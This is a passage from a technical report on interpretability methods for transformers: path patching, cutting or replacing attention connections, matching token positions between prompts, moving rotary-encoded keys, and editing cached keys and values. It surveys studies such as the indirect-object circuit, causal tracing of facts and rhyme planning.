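| Duplicate-token heads | second "John" | first "John" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
| Induction heads | second "John" | "went" | values of the S-inhibition heads |
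| S-inhibition heads | final "to" | second "John" | queries of the name-mover heads |
| Name-mover heads | final "to" | "Mary" | logits |

The S in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here "John". When the researchers patched the path from four S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary". The researchers focused on queries partly because "Mary" comes early in the sentence, so its key can contain little about the task and, in this prompt, nothing about the second "John".

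Further patches showed that the S-inhibition heads pass on both the repeated name and its earlier position. Reversing only the position information changed the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model preferred the wrong name. Reversing only the name information lowered it to 1.77. The heads therefore send largely position information, which a researcher who looked only for the word "John" would have missed.

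The circuit on its own reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference, but it was incomplete. Removing all three name movers reduced the full model's logit difference by only 5%, because other heads compensated. Wang and colleagues added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. Even then, removing some sets of heads affected the circuit and the full model differently, by up to 3.09 logits. Freezing doesn't prevent this compensation when the receiver is a query, because the later heads can still change their outputs in the last run.

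Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, whose tests of induction heads came up earlier, extended the method from pairs of components to any set of complete paths. They copy each shared part of the computation until every path has its own copy of the input. For a network with two blocks, $f_0$ and $f_1$, that each add to the running state, the output becomes

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0$$

In an ordinary run, all four inputs are the same. Setting only $x_3$ to the donor's input tests the path through both blocks, while the other three paths keep the recipient's input. Each further block doubles the number of paths, so in practice researchers have to group them.

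Researchers still use path patching. *A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026), which studies how models choose between singular and plural pronouns, applies it to units as small as one token's value at one head. It tests positions $p$ in the interval $d \le p \le r$, where $d$ is the position of the corrupted token and $r$ is the position of the last token.

### Cutting one connection in a bracket-matching model

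In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) asked whether a model uses the information that researchers can read from its states. They trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings such as "([{}])", with 20 to 40 types of bracket. To predict a closing bracket, the model has to find the most recent unmatched opening bracket.

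Simple probes could recover how deeply the brackets were nested and, less well, how far apart two tokens were in the nesting structure. Removing the depth directions from the states did not lower accuracy on the harder tasks. Removing a two-dimensional distance subspace had no effect either, while removing random subspaces of the same size lowered accuracy by about 20 percentage points. But cutting the second-layer connection to the matching opening bracket lowered accuracy on pairs at least ten positions apart by 96.7 points, compared with 1.4 points for cutting a random connection.

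The collapse is good evidence that these models depend on that connection. The random control adds less evidence than it appears to, because the head puts about 98% of its attention on the matching bracket. A random connection therefore usually has a tiny weight, and cutting it could hardly change the output. Cutting the connection to the matching bracket also multiplies the other weights by about 50. The head then outputs a mixture of brackets to which it normally gives almost no weight, which may push the model towards a wrong answer as well as removing the information it needs.

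I'd also be careful about concluding that the model doesn't use depth and distance. Sharma and colleagues fitted their probes to the state after the last block. If they removed the directions at the same point, as their description suggests, the removal came too late to change which bracket the head attended to. They also removed the matching directions from the queries and keys and recomputed the attention. With 8 to 32 dimensions removed, the weight on the correct bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89. They don't report a random comparison for this test, so some of the drop could be general damage, but the result suggests that the decodable directions help the head find the bracket.

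The layer of the cut mattered too. In a second task, the model had to match a verb to its subject, and cutting the second-layer connection between them reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. The fourth model carried some of the information in its first layer and failed at the task only when the connection was cut in both layers. The second-layer cut alone would therefore have been misleading about whether the verb position gets information from the subject.

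### Replacing what one route carries

A cut can show that a reader needs something from a source, but several kinds of information may be available there. Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, separated them in an arithmetic model. They trained three 10-layer transformers to find one digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$, where $D$ gives the digit's place, counted from 0 on the right:

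$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B$$

The prompt gives $N$, $B$ and $D$ in that order. For $N=255$, $B=16$ and $D=1$, the answer is 15. The models reached 99.83% accuracy on combinations of number and base that were not in the training data.

Linear probes recovered $N/B^D$ from the state at the $D$ token with an $R^2$ of 0.96. This could mean that the model computes the quotient there and sends it to the output positions for the remaining steps.

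The researchers first cut the output positions' attention to the $D$ token. Cutting it in the first layer alone did not affect accuracy. Cutting it in the first two layers lowered accuracy to 73%, and cutting it in all ten lowered it to 32%. They could cut it in the last six layers with almost no loss. Cutting it in the last eight left accuracy at 91%, but cutting it in the last nine lowered accuracy to 35%. So the output depends on information from the $D$ token, mainly in the early layers, but the cuts don't show whether that information is the quotient or just $D$.

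Darade and Thorat inserted the donor's key and value for the $D$ token only where the output positions attend to it. The output positions kept their own queries, all other positions attending to $D$ used its original key and value, and the state at $D$ stayed unchanged. With this replacement in the second layer only, the model gave the donor's answer in 68% of cases and its original answer in 25%.

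They then replaced the route in every layer, using donors that differed in only one of the three inputs. If the output relied on the quotient from this route, changing any one of the inputs should have affected the answer.

| Input that differs in the donor | Original answer | Donor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| $N$ | 100% | 0% |
| $B$ | 100% | 0% |
| $D$ | 0% | 99.84% |

The effects for $N$ and $B$ were both zero but could have been nonzero. The $D$ token comes after both inputs, and the probes show that its state varies with them. Each donor also had a different correct answer that could have been transferred. The result is strong evidence that this connection carries information about which digit to report, and that the output doesn't rely on the quotient at $D$.

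The output might still receive the same quotient by another route and ignore a conflicting copy from $D$. A search for a smaller set of connections that could still do the task makes this less likely, because it found mostly separate routes for $N$, $B$ and $D$ into the output positions. The smaller circuit kept 93.4% accuracy. But Darade and Thorat didn't work out how the output positions combine the three inputs, so the model may still calculate a quotient there.

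### Choosing between a cut and a replacement

Darade and Thorat turned to replacement partly because cutting a connection can put the model in an unnatural state. A head that always reads a certain position in training can't be expected to work normally when that position disappears. Replacement gives the reading position a key and value that the model produced in a real run, though the model may still never have seen them combined with the rest of the recipient run. The donor run must also differ from the recipient in the right respect. In the arithmetic model, a donor with a different $N$ but the same $D$ would have suggested that the connection carried nothing, even though cutting it did severe damage.

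Gandikota and colleagues used both methods on one route in the vision-language model that found letters inside shapes. Sixteen heads at the final colon read the panel's location from the shape word. When the researchers blocked those heads' attention to the text, the model kept its answer in only 7.8% of cases, compared with 99.8% when they blocked 16 random heads. This shows the model needs the route, but the wrong answers could have come from losing the location or from general disruption.

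They therefore ran the model with a donor's location patched in at the shape word and saved the values at that position. In a fresh run with no other changes, they let only the 16 heads read those values. The answer changed to the letter at the donor's location in 89.0% of cases. In the reverse test, they left the donor's location in place at the shape word but gave the 16 heads the original values to read. The original answer came back in 99.8% of cases, so the patched location affected the answer almost entirely through those connections.

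## Matching positions between two prompts

If two prompts differ in one word and have the same number of tokens, position 7 in one corresponds to position 7 in the other. An extra token in one prompt shifts every later token in that prompt by one position. The donor state then has to come from the position that has the same role in the donor prompt, even if its number is different.

### One extra token

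Suppose a model completes the first prompt with "Oslo" and the second with "Rome", and a researcher wants to know whether the traveller's name causes the difference.

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient | When | the | long | meeting | ended | , | Anna | flew | to | |
| Donor | When | the | long | board | meeting | ended | , | Ben | flew | to |

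Copying the donor state at position 7 into position 7 replaces Anna's state with a comma's. The comma's state can contain information from earlier words, including "board", but not from Ben's name, which comes one position later. The logit for "Oslo" may well fall while the logit for "Rome" stays the same. The researcher might then conclude that Anna's state carries the destination and Ben's doesn't, without having copied Ben's state. The donor state copied into position 7 should come from position 8.

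The same mistake is just as misleading at the readout position. Position 9 is "to" in the recipient and "flew" in the donor, so a late patch there inserts a state that the model uses to predict "to".

Chat models wrap each message in special markers that are invisible in the text, and formatting can add extra ones. Pustovit (2026), in *Knowledge Packs*, found that formatting the system and user parts of a Llama-3.1 prompt separately adds a second start marker and an empty header, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points. In a patching experiment, these extra tokens would also shift every later position, so comparing the two prompts' token lists is safer than comparing their texts.

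### Making the positions line up

The usual way to match positions is to keep only prompts of equal length. *What's in a Name?* (2026), a study of how models interpret drug names, compares each real name with three altered versions. It keeps a set only if the four names have the same number of tokens as each other, and the four full prompts do too. It also requires a minimum difference in the model's answers. 168 sets met these requirements.

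Filtering also limits what the results apply to. *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) examines how models cope with four kinds of damaged input, but it patches only replaced words and misspellings, because deleting words or inserting distractors changes the token count. It also excludes misspellings that the tokenizer splits into a different number of pieces than the original word. The patching results therefore can't show how a model recovers from a missing word.

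Padding the shorter prompt keeps more examples but changes the input. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) adds padding tokens at the start of each segment until the segments match in length. Because this can alter the model's answer, the study discards samples with an absolute logit difference above 5 after padding. Anyone using padding should rerun both unpatched prompts to check that they still show the behaviour under study.

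The two prompts don't need to be the same length if the extra tokens all come at the start. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) puts a learned prefix of $m$ vectors before a logic problem to change the model's answer, and copies states from position $i$ of the ordinary run to position $i+m$ of the prefixed run. In 24 cases with a Gemma model, copying all the prompt's states at one layer undid 0.786 of the change, while copying only the answer token's state undid 0.012. Because the index is shifted correctly, copying the wrong token can't explain the 0.012.

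When one prompt has an insertion in the middle, positions with the same number still match until the first differing token, which is at position 4 in the table. The states before that token are identical, as the reachability rule implies. Pustovit tested a consequence by computing the keys and values for a set of facts without the question that followed them. On 700 questions, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B gave exactly the same answers with these keys and values as with the full prompt.

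At the first differing position, the same tokens precede both states, so any difference between the states comes from the token there. However, "meeting" and "board" still play different parts in their sentences. To the right of the insertion, the researcher can match the shared words by counting from the end, which pairs "flew" with "flew" but leaves "board" without a counterpart. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* compares prompts of 166 and 142 tokens, where the extra section also has no counterpart. It matches the shared sections by interpolating between section markers, a method discussed later in this report.

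### Circuits that distinguish positions

Matching positions by hand is impractical when a program searches for a circuit across hundreds of prompts. Many automatic methods avoid the problem by adding up each connection's scores over all positions. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) measured what this loses and proposed a method that keeps positions separate.

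They built on edge attribution patching, which Syed and colleagues introduced in 2023. An edge connects the output of one component, $u$, to the input of another, $v$. Patching every edge in turn would take too long, since GPT-2 small has about 593,000 of them on an average indirect-object prompt once each position counts separately. The method instead estimates each patch's effect on a metric $M$, such as the logit difference:

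$$g(u,v) \approx (z_u^{*} - z_u)\cdot \nabla_v M$$

Here $z_u$ and $z_u^{*}$ are the outputs of $u$ in the recipient and donor runs, and the gradient $\nabla_v M$ is the change in the metric per unit change in the input to $v$. If the two outputs differ by 2 and the gradient is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass computes the gradients for all edges.

This formula covers only components at the same position. To include attention between positions, Haklay and colleagues gave each pair of reader $t$ and source $s$ three edges per head, for the source's value, the source's key and the reader's query. They replace one of these vectors for that pair, recompute the head's output $z_t$ with the full softmax, and multiply the change by the gradient at that output:

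$$g \approx (z_t^{*} - z_t)\cdot \nabla_{z_t} M$$

The change in the head's output is therefore exact, and only its effect on the rest of the model is estimated. In the earlier example with two sources, replacing the second value raised the output from 8.81 to 10. With a gradient of 0.5, that edge would score about 0.6. Replacing the first key lowered the output to 5.0, so with the same gradient its edge would score about −1.9.

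The query edge uses the donor's query only in the score for one source, while an ordinary query patch uses it in every score. In that example, replacing the query in every score lowered the output to 1.19. Replacing it only in the first source's score gives 5.0, because the second source's score stays at 0. A query edge estimates how much one match matters, but the three edges can't measure the effect of replacing the query in every score.

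The program then builds the circuit backwards from the logits at the last position. At each step it adds whichever edge into the current circuit has the largest absolute score. At the end it removes anything that has no path from the input tokens.

### What adding up the positions loses

If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, its scores add up to zero, so a ranking that pools scores across positions can put the most important edge last. Pooling can also favour weak edges that act at many positions. An edge that scores 1.5 at each of two positions totals 3 and ranks above one that scores 2 at a single position.

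Haklay and colleagues measured both effects in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. To detect cancellation, they compared rankings based on plain sums over positions with rankings based on sums of absolute scores. The two disagreed on 17.1% of the top 1% of edges, while rankings made by the same method from different samples of prompts disagreed on 3.9%. To detect the bias towards widespread weak edges, they compared the sum of absolute scores with the largest absolute score. These rankings disagreed on 17.5%, compared with 3.6% between prompt samples. Pooling thus misplaces about one in six of the top edges, far more than sampling noise would explain.

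### Labelled spans

For prompts of unequal length, Haklay and colleagues divide each prompt into labelled spans in a fixed order, which they call a schema. In "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", the word "war" gets the label "subject", and so does the longer phrase "Black Plague" in another prompt. The score of an edge between two spans is the sum of the scores between their tokens, averaged over the prompts:

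$$g_S(e) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\ \sum_{e'\in f_x(e)} g_x(e')$$

$D$ is the set of prompts, and $f_x(e)$ contains the token-level edges in prompt $x$ that the span-level edge $e$ stands for. To test the circuit, the researchers translate it back into token-level edges for each prompt and ablate everything else. Scores can still cancel inside a span, so a span should group only tokens that have the same role.

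Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote schemas and applied them to the prompts. In one condition, it also received a mask marking the tokens to which the studied model's output was most sensitive. The mask helped on the greater-than task, where GPT-2 small must complete "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year. With it, Claude separated the first two digits of the starting year from the last two, as the human schema did. Without it, Claude put all four digits in one span, and the smaller circuits were less faithful.

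The automatic labels need checking. A labelling was valid if it put every token in exactly one span, in the right order. For one set of indirect-object prompts, three runs without the mask produced valid labels for 48.1%, 92.4% and 88.8% of prompts. The researchers used the best run for each task.

They evaluated circuits by size and faithfulness on 500 new prompts per task. Hard faithfulness is the share of prompts on which the circuit predicts the same token as the full model. Soft faithfulness is the circuit's score on the metric divided by the full model's. On the greater-than task, position-aware circuits had orders of magnitude fewer edges than pooled ones and were about as faithful. Position-aware circuits also reached high hard faithfulness at much smaller sizes on the indirect-object task, in both GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender-bias task in Llama. Circuits from masked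 schemas did about as well as those from human schemas.

Some of the saving in edges is automatic, because a pooled circuit has to include a chosen edge at all 12 positions of a greater-than prompt even if the edge matters at only one. The ranking errors suggest that pooling also selects worse edges, but comparing circuit sizes doesn't show how much each cause contributes.

The gender-bias task shows why a small circuit can be misleading. Haklay and colleagues chose prompts on which Llama links a pronoun to the wrong profession because of a stereotype. Small circuits often gave the right answer, but the biased answer returned as the circuits grew. A researcher who stopped at a small circuit because it answered correctly would have left out the part of the model that causes the bias.

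The spans in a schema must also appear in the same order in every prompt, because attention runs only from left to right. "When Mary and John went" and "When John and Mary went" put the two roles in the indirect-object task in opposite orders, so Haklay and colleagues treated them as separate datasets. A single schema could cover both only by putting the two names in one span, which would mix the signals the experiment is meant to separate. Llama-3's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into a three-digit token and a one-digit token, so the model couldn't do the greater-than task.

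### Moving a stored key

A whole residual-stream state can go from position 2 to position 3 without adjustment, because the model computes the new key at position 3. A stored key can't, because in most current models it already contains a rotation that depends on its old position. Su, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *RoFormer*, introduced this rotary position encoding. The model divides each query and key into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by an angle proportional to its position $p$:

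$$R(p)=\begin{pmatrix}\cos \omega p & -\sin \omega p\\ \sin \omega p & \cos \omega p\end{pmatrix}$$

Each pair has its own speed $\omega$. For a reader at $i$ and a source at $j$, the score before scaling is

$$\big(R(i)\,q_i\big)\cdot\big(R(j)\,k_j\big)=q_i^{\top}R(j-i)\,k_j$$

so the rotation contributes only the distance between the two positions. Moving a stored key $\tilde k_a$ from position $a$ to position $b$ means undoing the old rotation and applying the new one, which comes to a turn by the difference:

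$$\tilde k_b = R(b)\,R(a)^{-1}\,\tilde k_a = R(b-a)\,\tilde k_a$$

Suppose a single pair of coordinates turns by 30° per position, and the query and key are both (1, 0) before rotation. In the donor run, the source is at position 2 and the reader at position 4, so the stored key is (0.50, 0.87), the query is (−0.50, 0.87) and the score is 0.50. The recipient prompt has one more token at the start, which moves the source to position 3 and the reader to position 5, where the query is (−0.87, 0.50). Pasting in the stored key unchanged gives a score of 0, as if the source were three positions away instead of two. Turning the key by another 30° gives (0, 1) and restores the score of 0.50. Without that turn, the match would disappear even though the key's content was right.

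Values need no such correction because standard rotary encoding is not applied to them. *RoVE* (2026) notes an exception in DeepSeek-V4, whose compressed keys and values share one representation. Its values therefore also carry position information, so the model has to rotate the attention output back.

Hong and Zhang (2026), in *Compression Does Not End at Selection*, show how much the distance can matter. They gave Qwen2-7B a cache of selected parts of a long conversation, which left large gaps between the stored positions. The model answered questions about the conversation with 26.4% accuracy. Closing the gaps between the keys while leaving the question at its old position lowered accuracy to 8.4%. Also moving the question to right after the keys raised accuracy to 36.2%. The cache held the same content and values in all three cases, so the change in positions caused both shifts. An experimenter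 who moves a source should therefore check its distance from the reader as well as its rotation.

### Adding and averaging keys

Steering and mean ablation combine vectors from several prompts, but combining stored keys from different positions is unsafe. In the pair that turns 30° per position, the same key is (0.50, 0.87) at position 2 and (−0.50, −0.87) at position 8. Their average is (0, 0), which erases the content. Their difference is (1.00, 1.73), a large vector that a researcher might take for a difference in meaning. In a real head the pairs turn at different speeds, so averaging cancels some, weakens others and hardly affects the slowest, and no single rotation can repair the result.

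Pustovit had this problem when trying to steer a model by adding differences between caches. Changing both keys and values at strength 1 left only 27% of outputs as valid code. With only the values changed, Qwen3-8B produced valid code every time at strengths up to 2. Pustovit attributes the invalid outputs to the mixed rotations, which is plausible, but didn't test the keys again with their rotations aligned. Keys could also be more fragile because a small change in a score can redirect a head's attention.

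Rotating all keys to a common position before combining them, or working with them before rotation, avoids the problem. *Adaptive KV Cache Reuse for Fast Long-Context LLM Serving* (2026) stores unrotated keys for this reason and rotates them at their destination. A patch applied just before the model's own rotation step also avoids the problem.

Anyone rotating keys by hand has to reproduce the model's exact scheme. According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), Gemma 4 rotates every pair of numbers in a key in its sliding-window layers but only a quarter of the pairs in its full-attention layers, and the rotation speeds differ between the two layer types. Implementations also differ in whether they pair neighbouring numbers or numbers half a vector apart. The wrong pairing scrambles the key and affects every query head that shares it. Researchers can detect this mistake by rotating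 an unrotated key by hand and comparing the result with the model's own stored key. Moving a key to another position and back won't reveal it, because even a wrong rotation cancels out when reversed.

Even a correctly rotated key keeps traces of its old position. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri, 2026) found that attention in rotary models depends slightly on where tokens are in the sequence, as well as on the distance between them. Some of this effect comes from the causal mask, which spreads later tokens' attention over more positions, and some from the residual stream. The effect was concentrated in the first 25 tokens, so shifting a key by one position is riskier near the start of a prompt. Rotation also can't update the information the source token took from its original context, which is a larger problem when researchers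 move whole cached passages.

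## When later tokens have already read the information

A patch at the right position can still be applied too late, because later tokens may have already copied the relevant information from that position in a lower layer. The patch then doesn't change the output, however much the model relied on that information. Choosing where to intervene therefore means choosing a range of layers as well as a position.

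Suppose a model with four layers answers a question about a city. A comma after the city reads it in layer 2, the last token reads the comma in layer 3, and no other token passes the city on. Copying whole states from an Oslo prompt into a Lima prompt, one position and one layer at a time, would then give these recoveries:

| State copied | City | Comma | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| After layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
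| After layer 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After layer 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The city determines the whole answer, and the comma only copies information from it. But a researcher who patched only the states after layer 2 could conclude that the city is irrelevant, because patching it recovers nothing, and that the information originated at the comma, because patching the comma gives full recovery. Testing every layer reveals both mistakes and shows when the information was read. Patching the city works after layer 1 but not after layer 2, so a later token must have read it in layer 2.

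In real models, the change is usually more gradual, because several heads read the same source over several layers. The spatial-reasoning study described earlier found a similar shift to later positions at deeper layers.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) gives an example of a misleading zero. Laubrock asked language models whether German texts came from a human or an AI, both before and after supervised fine-tuning (training on example dialogues), and scored the answers by their sensitivity, which is 0 when they don't separate the two kinds of text. On textbook summaries, fine-tuning lowered the sensitivity of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, from 0.43 to −0.04.

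To find where in the prompt this change arises, Laubrock copied internal states from the fine-tuned version into the original one. Copying the states of the text's tokens at layer 16 left the sensitivity at 0.43. Copying them at layers 2 to 12 lowered it to between 0.21 and 0.33, a drop of 22% to 46% of the difference between the two versions. Laubrock points out that the lack of effect at layer 16 doesn't show that the text states are irrelevant, because later positions have by then read the original ones. In another model, OLMo 2, copying the text states had no effect at any of the 12 layers tested. That result is more informative because some of those layers were early enough for a change to reach the question.

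### Causal tracing of facts

The best-known maps of positions and layers come from causal tracing by Meng and colleagues in 2022. They added noise to the words naming the subject, then restored one clean state at a time to see which ones brought back the right answer. In a later replication on GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, noise on "Eiffel" lowered the model's probability of placing the Eiffel Tower in Paris from about 0.93 to 0.1. Restoring the state at the last token of "Eiffel" helped most in about layers 10 to 20, and restoring the state at the last token of the prompt helped from about layer 30.

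Meng and colleagues used such maps, and versions that restored only part of a layer, to argue that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. But a restored state also contains the results of earlier layers, as in the "Nobel Peace Prize" example, and other layers might have been able to perform the same computation.

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* examines this with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". It copies the subject's state after a given layer into all higher layers, so that they can't process the subject any further. On average, the model still answered correctly when the copied state came from layer 4.61 or later (of 32) in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 7.97 or later (of 36) in Qwen3 8B.

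The subject's state was ready by then, but later tokens had not finished reading it. When the study replaced the subject's states from that point upwards with those of another person, the model lost the right answer in more than 99% of cases.

In many cases, later tokens had also started reading earlier. The study gave the model another subject's states in the lower layers and the right subject's finished state in all the layers above. Llama still failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56.05%. Later tokens may have already picked up information about the wrong subject, or they may have needed something from the right subject's earlier states. This test can't distinguish between the two explanations, but in either case the finished state sometimes arrived too late.

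The study also searched for a minimal set of layers that have to process the subject. A third of these sets in Llama, and 78.6% in Qwen, skipped at least one layer. When the search could also use later layers, it found a different sufficient set in just over 80% of cases in both models. These alternatives ended at about layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. It is unclear whether the models use them in an ordinary run, since the search found them by disrupting the usual route.

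So the peak in a causal trace shows only that restoring the subject there helps, not that the fact is stored there.

### Relays inside a word

Information can pass through several tokens in turn, even within a single word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) artificially split words that a tokenizer normally keeps whole, for example "poor" into "po" and "or", so that the model has to combine the fragments. They measured its success by comparing the state at the last fragment with the state the model computes for the intact word, two layers from the top.

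They paired splits that the model handled well with splits that it handled badly, keeping all but one fragment the same. Copying the first fragment's state from the successful run into the failed one worked at the input but stopped working some layers later. How much later depended on how the model represents position. The first fragment stopped being essential by layer 1 or 2 (counting from 0) in models with rotary encoding, but remained essential until layers 5 to 8 in models that add a learned vector for each position. Patching at layer 4 would therefore have an effect in the models with learned vectors and almost none in those with rotary encoding, although both combine the fragments in much the same way.

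For longer words, Busigin and Pinter took a successful run and replaced the states of the middle fragments with those from a failed run. These fragments were the same tokens in both runs, so any harm had to come from information they had read from the first fragment. In five-token words, replacing a middle fragment's state did harm mainly within a window of two or three layers, which started about one layer later for each fragment further to the right. Before this window the fragment holds little information to pass on, and after it later fragments have already read that information.

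Researchers who save time by testing only every fourth layer could miss such a window. They could also underestimate a relay by testing one position at a time. Replacing all the middle fragments of five-token words together lowered the similarity to the intact word by up to 21%, about 1.6 times the sum of the drops from replacing each fragment separately, because the relays partly compensate for each other.

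These results cover only words that also exist as a single token, because the measure compares the split word with its intact version. Rare names and technical terms, which tokenizers actually split, may work differently.

### A rhyme held at a line break

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a model can hold a plan at a token with no obvious connection to it. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Steering these features there changed the final word, but steering them at other tokens had no effect.

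The researchers traced the features at the line break back to the sound of "it", the last word of the first line. The rhyme therefore originates before the line break, which holds candidate endings that the model has worked out from "it".

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. The prompts in each pair differed only in the rhyme word, for example "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. They copied one state at a time from one prompt into the other and counted how often the new line rhymed with the word in the prompt the state came from.

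In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the rhyme word worked well in the early layers but became much less effective from about layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same depth, and at layer 33 it produced the donor's rhyme in 63% of completions. In the 13 other models, patching the line break did almost nothing at any layer. Patching the rhyme word worked in all but the smallest models, and in the largest Qwen and Llama models it remained effective far beyond the depth at which it weakened in Gemma.

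In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) had studied the same question with steering. According to Ma and Rui's summary of the result, most open models of up to 30 billion parameters keep the plan at the rhyme word. So Anthropic's finding isn't a general rule for where to intervene in a poem.

Simple linear probes could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family, including the two in which patching the line break had no effect. Probing alone would therefore have given a different impression from patching. A later token can hold a copy of information that the model reads from another position.

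Ma and Rui also tested whether the rhyme travels from the rhyme word to the line break in Gemma-3-27B. They changed only the rhyme word's state, recorded what certain heads then wrote at the line break, and inserted those outputs into an otherwise normal run. Five heads in layers 28 and 30 were enough to produce the donor's rhyme in 57% of completions, close to the 63% from replacing the whole state. Random sets of heads never produced it. The inserted outputs differed from the normal ones only because of the change at the rhyme word, so this is much better evidence of where the rhyme information came from than a successful patch at the line break.

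Patching all layers at once hides the handover. It produced the donor's rhyme in 85% of completions when applied at the rhyme word and 67% when applied at the line break. These figures add up to more than 100% because the two positions are stages of one route, so changing either can change the answer. The exact percentages are uncertain because they come from only five prompt pairs, and the line-break figure at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs.

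### Changing one field in a finished cache

After prefill, every prompt token has already attended to earlier tokens at every layer, so changing one token's cached keys and values can affect only tokens that the model processes after the change. Li (2026), in *Models Take Notes at Prefill*, tested the consequences when one fact changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

The prompts give a model a rule and a field that the rule refers to. For example, the model may cancel an order only if its status is "pending", so changing the status to "shipped" changes the right action from cancelling the order to denying the request. In a prompt that Li prints almost in full, the field is an account role. The role takes up two of about 958 tokens, and the rules, the list of tools and the customer's request come after it.

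Li compared four states of the cache by the decision the model made at the last token. Recovery is 0 if the model acts on the old value and 1 if it acts as it would after reading the new one from scratch. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Cache state | Field's keys and values | Later tokens' keys and values | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stale | old | old | 0 |
| Field only | new | old | −0.028 |
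| Field and everything after it | new | recomputed | 1.0 |
| Fresh run | new | new | 1 |

The 1.0 in the third row is guaranteed, because updating the field and recomputing everything after it gives the same cache as a fresh run. The main finding is the −0.028, because the last token could have read the new value directly from the field and changed the model's decision.

Taken alone, that figure might suggest that the model ignores the order status. But the status is the only difference between the old and new prompts, so it must account for the whole change in the decision. The figures measure different effects. Write $Y(f,c)$ for the recovery with field $f$ and later tokens' cache $c$:

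$$\text{total effect} = Y(\text{new},\text{new}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = 1$$

$$\text{direct effect} = Y(\text{new},\text{old}) - Y(\text{old},\text{old}) = -0.028$$

The field's influence therefore travels almost entirely through the tokens after it, which read it during prefill. Li calls their stored states notes.

Li also tested this route on its own by leaving the field unchanged and replacing the later tokens' keys and values with those from a run with the opposite conclusion. In two Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, the output shifted to the opposite conclusion with a recovery of 0.98 to 1.02, even though the field still implied the original one. This confirms that the direct route is weak, but the replacement covers too much of the prompt to show which tokens matter.

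Copying only the eight later positions with the largest individual effects recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision in the same three models, while copying eight random later positions recovered at most 0.035. In one example, the most influential positions included the punctuation at the end of the rule and parts of the instruction just before the answer. The information is less concentrated in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, where eight random positions recovered about half of the decision and the eight with the largest effects recovered about 0.95.

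Li tested whether the later tokens contain only copies of the field by keeping the field the same and changing one word in the rule, which reversed the correct action. Copying the later tokens' keys and values between these two runs transferred the whole decision (0.998 to 1.009), while copying the changed word's keys and values transferred none of it (−0.007 to 0.007). The later tokens must therefore carry something besides the field.

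Later tokens that held only a copy of the changed rule word would also pass this test, so it doesn't fully establish that they contain the conclusion. Another experiment by Li gives stronger evidence. Li computed the average difference between states that lead to one action and states that lead to the other, using both values of the field for each action. The field and the rule word then each average out, leaving what depends on their combination. Inserting the donor state's component along this difference at one later token recovered 0.22 to 0.23 of the decision in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.01 for a random direction. The effect is modest, but it suggests that the model had already combined the field with the rule before it reached the last token.

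Refreshing only the field works when the model writes out its reasoning before deciding. On Qwen3-8B, this edit recovered the right decision every time with chain-of-thought and never without it. The model processes each reasoning token after the edit, so it can read the new field, work out the consequence again and pass it to later tokens. In one recorded case, the model wrote 926 tokens of reasoning after the edit, compared with 249 in a fresh run.

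The direct effect isn't always negligible without reasoning either. When the answer was nearly a copy of the field, refreshing the field alone recovered 0.25 to 0.63. Doing the same in Llama-3.1-70B recovered 0.55 when the field was part of a stored memory about a user. The size of the direct effect depends on the task and the model, and a near-zero effect seems most likely when the model has to derive a conclusion from the field.

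### Hiding old text after the model has read it

A late mask has the same limitation as a late edit. If researchers stop a question from attending to an old record, the tokens between the record and the question still contain whatever they read from the record earlier. *Positions Are Not Facts* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of a record's influence survives this way.

The models received a list of facts followed by updates. In one example, the initial facts are that Mike Mignola created the character Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator, so the correct answer to a question about who employs the creator changes from Dark Horse Comics to Pixar.

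After the model had read the whole list, Zhou and colleagues hid the replaced record from the question and the answer. In a second condition, they also recomputed all the later states with the record hidden, keeping every token at its original position. In a third, they deleted the record's cache entries and moved the later entries up to close the gap, without changing the information those entries already held. The table gives accuracy on 600 questions about the earlier records.

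| Model | Record visible | Hidden after prefill | Later states rebuilt without it | Entries deleted, later ones moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% |
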